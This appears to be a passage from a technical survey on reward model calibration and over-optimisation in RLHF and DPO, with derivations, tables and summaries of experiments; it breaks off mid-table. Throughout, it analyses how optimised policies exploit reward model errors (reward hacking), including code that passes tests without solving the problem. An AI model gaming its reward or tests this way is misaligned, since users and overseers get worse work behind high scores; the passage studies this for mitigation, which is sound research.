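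Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for the overall benchmark score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two a small slip ruins the whole answer, so confidence is a weaker guide to correctness. Part of the overall correlation may come from the way calibration error is calculated. If two models both have 95% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.25. A correlation can therefore appear even if all the models have similar score gaps.

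Measured calibration errors vary widely. On RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 70% for its baseline, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Two versions of the paper's own reward model had ECEs of 10.6% and 5.2%, with accuracies of 81% and 91%. These models predict a distribution over quality levels and are not Bradley–Terry models, so the figures are little evidence of how overconfident a standard reward model is. They do suggest that accuracy and calibration can improve together.

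None of these studies quite measures overconfidence as defined here, because their benchmarks designate a right answer for each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer a 75% chance of being preferred because a quarter of ordinary labellers would choose the other one. If the benchmark always counts the correct answer as the winner, this model looks underconfident, and a model with inflated score gaps looks better. A direct test would collect many human labels on each pair and compare the split with the score gap. Thies and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Halpern and others that comes closer, since it trains several reward functions to match the distribution of annotators' choices.

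### Epochs, penalties and smoothed labels

The simplest protection is to stop training early. During the first epoch, or pass through the data, each pair is new to the network, so its label can't have been memorised yet. Each update then follows, on average, the gradient of the loss on new data. The separability argument therefore applies mainly from the second epoch on.

Ouyang and colleagues found an exception that fits this account when they trained the InstructGPT reward model. When a labeller ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When they shuffled those pairs through the dataset, the model overfit within a single epoch, so they put all the pairs for a prompt in the same batch.

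Zhu and colleagues tested repeated epochs in a controlled experiment. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and sampled labels from its scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. They then trained models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. Because the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, inconsistent preferences can't explain the rise. Inflated gaps between scores would produce such a rise, but some of it may come from worse rankings, since Zhu and colleagues report the loss without a separate measure of calibration.

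The theory also shows why very short training limits overconfidence. After one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A response that won its only comparison gets one unit, and one that won 731 of 1,000 gets 462. This keeps rarely compared pairs from producing extreme scores, but the scores aren't calibrated, because a response that wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons gets 200 units, while one that wins nine out of nine gets only nine.

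Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, replaces each label after every epoch with a weighted average of the old label and the model's prediction. With the weight of 0.7 they gave the prediction for neural networks, a label of 1 and a prediction of 60% become a label of 0.72. The test loss of models trained this way fell and then levelled off.

The theorem behind the method states that the process has a single resting point, at equal scores. That is true only when some labels on a pair disagree. When they all agree, as they must for a pair with one label, the equations in the paper have a whole curve of resting points. Training from equal scores stops at the gap u that solves

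σ(−u) = κu,

where κ is the speed at which the labels change divided by the speed at which the pair changes the scores. A penalty of ½λu² on the gap gives the same equation with λ in place of κ. For singly labelled pairs, then, data smoothing works like an ordinary penalty, and a stronger one for rarer pairs.

| λ or κ | Gap after one win | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 100% |
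| 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 0.48 | 0.69 | 67% |

To reduce overconfidence, a penalty must limit the gap between the two scores in a pair. *RewardUQ* uses one penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values, which limits the gap indirectly, and another that pushes the sum of the two scores towards zero. The second penalty sets the zero point of the scale, which comparisons don't determine, but it doesn't limit the gap. For example, scores of 10 and −10 incur no penalty.

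Label smoothing assumes instead that a share ε of the labels is wrong. It minimises

−(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u),

and for a single label the best gap is log((1 − ε)/ε). An ε of 0.1 gives 2.2, and an ε of one third gives the Bayesian answer of 0.69. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a loss of this type in terms of its gradient. One part, scaled by 1 − ε, pushes hardest on pairs that the model gets wrong, and the other, scaled by ε, pushes back on pairs it already gets right.

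Smoothing can also shrink score gaps too much. If a network cannot memorise individual pairs, its scores already reflect disagreement among the labels of similar pairs. Where 73% of labels favour a, the correct gap is 1, but smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers it to 0.77. The right amount of smoothing therefore depends on both how much the network memorises and how many labels are wrong.

Developers can also correct the scores afterwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration layer wherever an application needs real probabilities, for example to decide which requests need a safety check. The simplest version divides all the score gaps by one number, chosen on held-out pairs. This can fix the average level of confidence without changing any ranking, but it adjusts a memorised gap exactly as much as a justified one of the same size.

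### DPO when every label agrees

DPO has no separate reward model whose training a developer could stop early, and this made the problem visible soon after the method appeared. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered two responses of which labellers always prefer a to b. The optimal policy satisfies

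π*(b)/π*(a) = [ π_ref(b)/π_ref(a) ] · e^(−u/β),

where u is the log odds that a wins. If u is infinite, b gets probability zero for every value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

This can happen even when preferences aren't deterministic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can look like 100% in a small sample. If a is preferred to b 80% of the time, three labels will all favour a 51% of the time. The true log odds of 1.39 would reduce b's probability relative to a to 25% of its reference value with β = 1, and to 87% with β = 10. A unanimous sample makes the estimated log odds infinite, so the relative probability falls to zero for both values of β.

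"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that the older two-stage method is more robust than DPO because its reward models underfit. The scores that best fit unanimous labels are infinite, but regularised training keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty remains effective. On this view, DPO loses that protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model. The explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it with an observation about common practice, not with an experiment that varies how closely the reward model fits its labels.

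Their alternative, identity preference optimisation or IPO, replaces the log odds with the plain probability of winning, which can't exceed one. In practice it fits the log ratio

h = log[ π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ] − log[ π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ]

by least squares. The target is 1/β for a record and 0 for its swapped copy, in which h changes sign. The best compromise for a single label is h = 1/(2β), so the gap is finite and the penalty still works. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) writes the target as 1/β, which is the same loss with β defined to be twice as large.

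IPO therefore breaks the link between the policy and the log odds. If labellers compare only two responses and prefer one of them at rate p, the best gap h is (2p − 1)/(2β). With β = 1, that is 0.25 for 75% agreement and 0.49 for 99%, whereas the log odds are 1.1 and 4.6. The gap stays finite, but applying the logistic function to an IPO policy's log ratios, as with DPO, makes almost unanimous preferences look nearly even.

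## How optimisation turns reward model error into exploitation

Optimisation changes which of a reward model's errors matter. The density ratio π/μ between the optimised policy π and the training distribution μ limits how much the policy can exploit those errors. Most errors do much less damage than this limit allows.

### From training error to policy error

For a given prompt, let e(y) be the proxy reward of response y minus its true reward. The policy's average error is the error on the training distribution, weighted by the density ratio:

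E_π[ e ] = E_μ[ (π/μ) · e ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square (RMS) values. The average squared ratio is 1 + χ²(π‖μ), so

E_π[ e ] ≤ √( 1 + χ²(π‖μ) ) · √( E_μ[ e² ] ).

The second factor is the RMS error on the training distribution, and the first is the most by which optimisation can multiply that error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality, up to constants, to analyse how well one can select responses with an imperfect reward model.

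In the earlier example of over-optimisation, response C had a training probability of 1% and a score of 3, while its true reward was −1. The error is 4 on C and zero elsewhere, so the RMS error is 0.4. At β = 0.5 the chi-squared divergence was 27.7, which gives a multiplier of 5.36 and a bound of 2.14 on the policy's average error. The actual average was 2.13. The bound is exact when the density ratio is proportional to the error. The policy is optimised using the scores, not the errors, but here the most overrated response also has the highest score, so raising the score has nearly the same effect as raising the error.

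Since comparisons don't fix the zero of the scale, a constant error is harmless, and removing it gives a sharper version. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward from their averages under μ. Then

proxy gain − true gain ≤ √( χ²(π‖μ) ) · SD_μ(e),

where SD_μ(e) is the standard deviation of the error on the training distribution. This bound is zero when the policy hasn't moved from μ.

### Best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting

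To find the density ratio for best-of-n sampling, suppose no two responses have the same score, and let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below y. For the method to return y, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The density ratio π/π_ref is therefore n·u^(n−1), which never exceeds n. Averaging its square over u from 0 to 1 gives

1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1).

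With n = 16 this is 8.3, so the multiplier is 2.9.

The usual formula for the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, comes from the same ratio. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper bound, which many papers had wrongly treated as exact. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or about 0.005 nats for n = 16 and δ = 0.00001. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the result to other divergences, and the chi-squared formula above is also an upper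 bound in general.

The optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective reweights the reference policy by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. If the proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s under the reference policy, tilting raises their mean by s²/β and leaves their standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence is then s²/(2β²), and 1 + χ² is e^(s²/β²), or e^(2·KL). The multiplier √(1 + χ²) is therefore e^KL.

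| n | KL (nats) | Multiplier, best-of-n | Multiplier, tilting with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 11 | 95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 170 | 22,000 |

At 10 nats, the two methods raise the proxy reward by similar amounts, about 4.3 standard deviations for best-of-n and 4.5 for tilting, but their multipliers differ by a factor of more than 100. Best-of-n limits the density ratio to n, while tilting has no limit, so a few responses with very large ratios dominate tilting's chi-squared divergence.

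Best-of-n has close to the lowest multiplier possible for its KL divergence. Jensen's inequality gives 1 + χ² ≥ e^KL, so at 10 nats every policy has a multiplier of at least 148. KL divergence sets no upper limit on the multiplier. A policy that gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in ten billion draws, and otherwise leaves the reference policy unchanged, has a KL divergence of 0.17 nats and a multiplier of 1,000. A limit on KL divergence therefore doesn't determine how much a policy can exploit errors. Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because a policy can change in ways that increase it without affecting either reward.

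The methods also respond differently to the size of an error, because best-of-n uses only the ranking, while tilting uses the scores. In the three-response example, tilting raises the mean true reward from 0.39 to at most 0.49, because C's score of 3 sharply increases its probability even when the tilting is weak. Best-of-6 reaches 0.84, and would do so even if C's score were 300. But best-of-n still fails when n is large enough. At n = 100, it returns C 63% of the time, and the mean true reward is −0.27.

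*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. This method becomes best-of-n as β falls to zero, and approaches exponential tilting as n grows. In the paper's experiments, the smoothing reduced over-optimisation, especially when the proxy reward was poor.

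All these ratios are relative to the reference policy. If a reward model's labels came from other models' responses, with distribution μ, then π/μ is the product of π/π_ref and π_ref/μ. Best-of-16 limits π/π_ref to 16, but π_ref/μ can be any size.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Two hypothetical reward models both have a mean absolute error of 0.04. The first is wrong by 0.04 on every response, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The second is exactly right on 99% of responses and too high by 4 on the remaining 1%.

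Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, bounds the reward model's average error under the policy by a power mean of its error on the training distribution times a power mean of the density ratio. Using a higher power for the error allows a lower power for the ratio. The table gives the ratio's power means for best-of-n, with the reference policy as the training distribution.

| Measure of training error | First model | Second model | Multiplier, n = 16 | Multiplier, n = 1,000 |
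|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 16 | 1,000 |
| RMS error | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 22 |
| Fourth root of the mean fourth power | 0.04 | 1.26 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Largest error | 0.04 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

No policy can exploit the first model by more than 0.04. For the second model at n = 16, the mean absolute error gives the tightest bound, 16 × 0.04 = 0.64. The actual exploitation is 0.59 if the overrated responses also have the highest scores. At n = 1,000 the same calculation gives 40, which is too loose to be useful. The largest error gives a bound of 4, which the policy nearly reaches. The harder a policy optimises, the more its exploitability depends on high powers of the error, and in the limit only the largest error matters.

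Aminian and colleagues use an error measure that makes this transition explicit:

(1/t) · log E_ref[ e^(t·e²) ],

where t is the strength of the tilting, 1/β. As t approaches zero, this becomes the mean squared error, which is 0.16 for the second model. It rises to 6.9 at t = 0.5 and 11.4 at t = 1, and approaches the largest squared error, 16, as t grows.

A bound that uses the KL divergence needs even more from the errors. For any t > 0,

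E_π[ e ] ≤ ( KL(π‖μ) + log E_μ[ e^(te) ] ) / t.

The average of e^(te) depends on every power of the error. If this average is infinite for every t > 0, limiting the KL divergence does not limit the policy's average error.

### Independent errors

These bounds describe the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated on the outputs that optimisation favours. Suppose instead that the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy reward is their sum, so it has a standard deviation of √2. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 sampling raises the proxy reward by an average of 2.5, of which half is true reward and half is error.

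Gao and colleagues derive the general rule. If the true reward X and the error Z are independent and normal, a response with proxy reward x̂ has an expected true reward of

E[X] + ( x̂ − E[X] − E[Z] ) · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) ).

This always rises with x̂. Selection inflates the score, but it never makes the responses worse.

The worst-case bound on the average error at n = 16 is 2.9, and the actual error is 1.25. With stronger optimisation the difference becomes enormous. Tilting by 10 nats raises the proxy reward by 6.3 and the true reward by 3.2, so the average error is also 3.2, while the chi-squared bound is 22,000. The KL divergence gives a much better bound here because normal errors have very light tails. Mroueh shows that the average of any quantity whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, with standard deviation σ, can rise by at most

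σ · √( 2 · KL(π‖π_ref) ).

Applied to the error, this gives 4.5 at 10 nats.

The true reward falls below its starting level only if the average error rises by more than the proxy reward does. Laidlaw and colleagues give a condition that excludes this. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. After rescaling both to have a standard deviation of 1, one can write the proxy as ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times something uncorrelated with it. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument limits how far the uncorrelated part can rise, which gives

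true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ),

with each gain in standard deviations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the resulting objective, which penalises the chi-squared divergence less as ρ approaches 1.

In the three-response example, ρ is 0.72 and the bound is close to the actual change in true reward. At β = 1.5 it guarantees a rise of at least 0.08, and the actual rise is 0.10. At β = 0.5 it allows a fall of up to 0.58, and the actual fall is 0.53. The bound is much looser for the independent normal errors. It guarantees a small gain at n = 4, but at n = 16 it allows a loss of up to 0.2, although the true reward rises by 1.25.

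### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can still ruin optimisation if very large ones are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

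The construction moves a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the score exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for x above 1.

| Policy's chance of a high score | Meaning of "high" | Rise in mean score | KL (nats) | Chi-squared multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | above 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 1 in 100,000 | above 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

Both policies raise the mean score by the same amount. The second has a far smaller KL divergence than the first but a larger chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared limit would rule out a policy that a KL limit allows.

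If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero leaves it almost unchanged, so the rise in the proxy is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues named this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. The theorem covers language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. It shows that policies can raise the proxy this way while the KL divergence stays near zero, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to let the KL divergence grow as well.

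They also prove that if responses are selected for scoring above a threshold, and the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward of the selected responses returns to its average before selection as the threshold rises. A moderate threshold can still improve quality, so quality may rise and then fall, but in the limit it is no worse than without optimisation.

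Their tests found little sign of heavy tails in actual reward models. They used the open reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens gave ambiguous results. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and raise the mean score by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might find a more exploitable sequence, and a light-tailed score doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, since heavy tails in the error and the true reward could cancel. Still, heavy tails don't seem to be the main problem for these models.

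### Errors that depend on quality

With independent errors and light enough tails, tilting turns out to be surprisingly safe. If the proxy is the true reward V plus an error X, the tilting factor splits in two:

e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β).

When V and X are independent under the reference policy, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the policy's true rewards are distributed as if it had optimised the true reward with the same β. The error only adds to the KL divergence, and accounts for half of it in the normal example.

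Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided the true reward has no upper limit. Their formal statement omits the requirement that the error X and the true reward V be independent, though they list it in their discussion. The theorem fails without it. For example, if X = −2V, the proxy X + V equals −V, so optimisation lowers the true reward.

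Even if the error averages zero at every level of quality, selecting for higher proxy scores may not increase the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As the selection threshold rises, nearly all the selected responses come from this noisy middle range. The paper gives the limit of their true reward as 0, but it is 1, because the responses in that range with the highest V need the smallest error to reach a high proxy score.

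The true reward can fall well below its starting level if the reward model's scores are noisiest on poor responses. Suppose 99% of responses are ordinary, with standard normal true rewards that the model scores perfectly. The other 1% are defective, with a true reward of −2, and their scores are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3, so the overall RMS error is only 0.3. Suppose we then keep only the responses that score above a threshold.

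| Threshold | Share of responses kept | Defective among those kept | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | 1% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1 in 43 | 4% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 in 550 | 26% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 3,900 | 88% | 5.0 | −1.2 |

Mild selection removes defective responses because their average score is low. As selection gets stronger, it starts to favour them, because only a large error produces a very high score and defective responses are more likely to have one. The responses selected this way are much worse than unselected ones, even though no error here is heavy-tailed or biased.

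Errors can also grow as the policy leaves the training data, even without noise. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better everywhere. Let x be a standardised length with a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, and let the true reward be x − 0.2x². The best straight-line fit on the training distribution rises by 1 for each unit of x and has a correlation of 0.96 with the true reward. Tilting by this proxy shifts the mean of x by m, which gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats from the reference policy. The mean proxy reward rises by m, but the mean true reward changes by m − 0.2m². The mean true reward peaks at m = 2.5, or 3.1 nats, and beyond 12.5 nats it is lower than before optimisation.

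Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to be the main reason true reward fell in their experiments, since independent normal noise can't produce a fall. Kwa and colleagues likewise point to dependence between error and quality, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Neither paper isolates the cause. If this explanation is right, we need to know which responses a reward model's errors affect as well as how large the errors are.

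### When low training error guarantees a good policy

Theorists usually measure the outcome by regret, which is the true reward of the best policy, or another comparison policy, minus that of the chosen policy. For a fixed training distribution μ, a low enough training error guarantees low regret. If every response has probability at least q under μ, the error on any one response is at most the RMS error divided by √q. A policy that maximises the proxy then has regret of at most twice this bound.

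This guarantee has no practical value for text. If the rarest response had a probability of one in a billion, keeping regret below 1 would require an RMS error below 0.000016. For any fixed RMS error above zero, a terrible response can be so rare in the training distribution that the reward model could rate it best without exceeding that error.

Coverage conditions aim for something more useful by asking only that the data cover certain policies. Huang and colleagues prove that the square root of the coverage coefficient, 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref), is unavoidable in the worst case. Take any method that sees only the reference policy and an imperfect reward model. For any coverage level C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a problem in which the method's regret, compared with a policy of coverage at most C, is at least

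¼ · √C · (RMS error).

With C = 100 and an RMS error of 0.1, the regret is at least 0.25. More computation doesn't help, because the reward model lacks the information needed to find the better responses.

For best-of-n they prove an upper bound that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, is

C/n + √n · (RMS error).

The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparison policy's. The second term rises because the reward model has more chances to pick an overrated response. This second term is the change-of-measure bound again, with a multiplier of about √(n/2) for best-of-n. The paper also constructs problems in which the regret does grow in proportion to √n, up to logarithms, so the growth is not an artefact of the proof.

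With C = 10 and an RMS error of 0.01, the two terms balance at n = 100, where each is 0.1. The best possible method would have a regret of about 0.03. Best-of-n can match that rate under uniform coverage, a stricter condition that limits the comparison policy's largest density ratio instead of its average. But the largest ratio is often far greater than the average, and for a tilted policy it can be exponentially large even when average coverage is moderate.

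These results take the reward model's error as given, whereas work on learning from a fixed set of preference labels examines how many labels are enough. In their earlier paper on KL regularisation, Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee by which policies the data must cover. The weaker requirement is to cover only the good policy that one hopes to match. The stronger is to cover every policy the method might choose, including bad ones, because the learned reward for an uncovered policy may be mistakenly high. Methods that simply maximise the learned reward generally need the stronger coverage.

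*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) uses an example with three responses to show how DPO can fail when one of them is missing from the data. The true rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, however the remaining probability is split between a and c. A policy that gives a and c half each therefore fits the data perfectly, but its mean true reward is 0.5, lower than the reference policy's 0.675.

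Liu and colleagues remove this freedom by choosing the policy that does best against a pessimistic reward model, one that fits the labels but gives the policy a low reward. With N labels, their bound on the regret is proportional to C²/√N, where C is their own measure of how well the data cover the comparison policy. If C doubles, the same guarantee requires 16 times as many labels.

Their practical version adds an imitation term to the DPO loss, which in the example moves all the probability to a. Huang and colleagues object that the guarantee carries over to this version only if the set of possible policies is convex, which isn't true for language models. They construct a case where the guarantee fails without convexity. The imitation term may still be useful in practice, since it improved on DPO in Liu and colleagues' tests on two standard benchmarks for chat models, but the theorem doesn't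 explain the improvement.

Aouad and colleagues ask how much true reward a set of labels can support at all. In their model every response has an independent normal true reward with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can raise the mean true reward by more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

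M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. With 60,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second term in the minimum is 4.8 nats, and the gain can't exceed 3.1σ. Increasing the KL beyond 4.8 nats doesn't raise this limit, and doubling the limit would take about 100 billion comparisons.

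The model leaves out a network's ability to infer the quality of a new response from similar labelled ones. A real reward model can therefore do better than this ceiling, but only to the extent that it generalises correctly.

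## Measured over-optimisation compared with the predictions

The theory of density ratios makes four predictions about reward models that experiments can check.

1. The gap between proxy and true reward grows as the policy moves away from the training data.
2. More preference labels raise the true reward a policy can reach and delay its fall.
3. A reward model's errors are largest on responses that were rare in its training data.
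4. In the worst case, the gap grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

The exponential growth is the upper limit from the change-of-measure inequality, so an experiment can only show how close real errors come to it.

These predictions do not cover fixed graders, such as a program that runs unit tests. A policy can exploit a fixed grader too, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. But such a grader is not learned from preference labels, so it contains no learned ratio and has no training distribution for the policy to leave.

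### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing a curve of true reward with human labels is expensive because every point needs many of them. Gao and colleagues therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the source of truth, or "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the initial policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

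The main limit of the design, as they acknowledge, is that it doesn't measure any difference between the labels and what people want. The proxies and the gold model may also share errors, which would hide some of the exploitation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of this from evaluating the same policies with two judges. A judge trained on the same preference data as the proxies detected less reward hacking than a general language model not trained on those data.

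An imperfect gold model can also make proxies look worse than they are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that independent noise in the gold score adds the same variance to every proxy's measured error, so the noise looks like a flaw that all the proxies share.

Gao's labels were also unrealistically consistent. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design but flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They still saw over-optimisation.

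### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both α and β changed with the size of the proxy under best-of-n, but only β did under reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

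The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between proxy and gold under best-of-n is the sum of a term in d and a term in d². This agrees with the first prediction and is far below the worst case. Between 1 and 10 nats, such a gap grows at most tenfold, while the worst-case multiplier grows more than 90-fold for best-of-n and about 8,000-fold for exponential tilting.

KL values from different experiments are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Logged values can also mislead. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a legal-reasoning model fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the reported KL rose only to about 0.007. That figure is probably an average per token, in which case the KL from the starting model would be a few nats for a response of several hundred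 tokens. If it were the KL of whole responses, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much a small KL can change any probability, would limit the fall to about 8 percentage points. The measured fall was larger, though chance may explain part of the difference because the test had only 84 questions.

### Direct alignment and newer judges

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, yet they over-optimise in much the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half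 the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain.

The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so under IPO. With a loose constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after about a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse. Training had not yet repeated any comparisons, so memorised labels are unlikely to have caused the decline.

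*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that read two stories and write a verdict. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, labelled data for smaller judges, which then trained policies on fresh pairs of stories. Some of these smaller judges answered directly and others reasoned first. With a reasoning judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training under reasoning judges, and 60 under direct ones.

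In another experiment, weakening the KL penalty improved the gold rating almost throughout. Peak ratings rose from 357 to 1,122 as the estimated KL rose from 0.06 to 0.89 nats. This is consistent with the theory, because a policy so close to its starting point can do little to exploit the judge. But KL from the starting policy understates the distance from the judges' training data here, since the judges learned from human-written stories.

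Their results also show limits to how far one can trust a gold judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. When a different model compared the best stories from policies trained with direct and reasoning judges, it preferred the direct-judge stories in only 42 of 80 cases, although the gold judge had clearly favoured them.

Reward models trained on human preferences show a similar gap between training and test scores. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and others split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. When a policy was optimised against one model, the other model's score began to fall behind after about 150,000 training samples. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models shared the same pretraining data, so the test may understate the problem. *Predicting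 Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to predict the gain from optimising a fixed proxy, but only for small KL, where the theory predicts the least over-optimisation.

### The effect of more labels

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but α and β did not follow a simple formula.

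Aouad and colleagues looked for such a formula with newer models. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes, using up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192, or 8 nats. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80% for √M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. On the fitted curve, doubling the largest dataset would add only about 9% of what the proxies gained between 600 and 300,000 labels.

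The larger datasets also contained more prompts and gave the proxies more training steps. A proxy trained on 600 comparisons got one update, and one trained on 300,000 got 500. Gao and colleagues tested the effect of training steps in their own setting and found that four passes through the same labels changed nothing, while four times as many labels helped substantially. Wider coverage of prompts could still account for some of the improvement that Aouad and colleagues attribute to the number of labels.

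### Coverage, accuracy and reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of the third prediction. It used one gold model to label all the data and varied only how many prompts had responses from the policy itself. The remaining prompts had responses from other models, taken from UltraFeedback.

| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
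|---|---|---|---|
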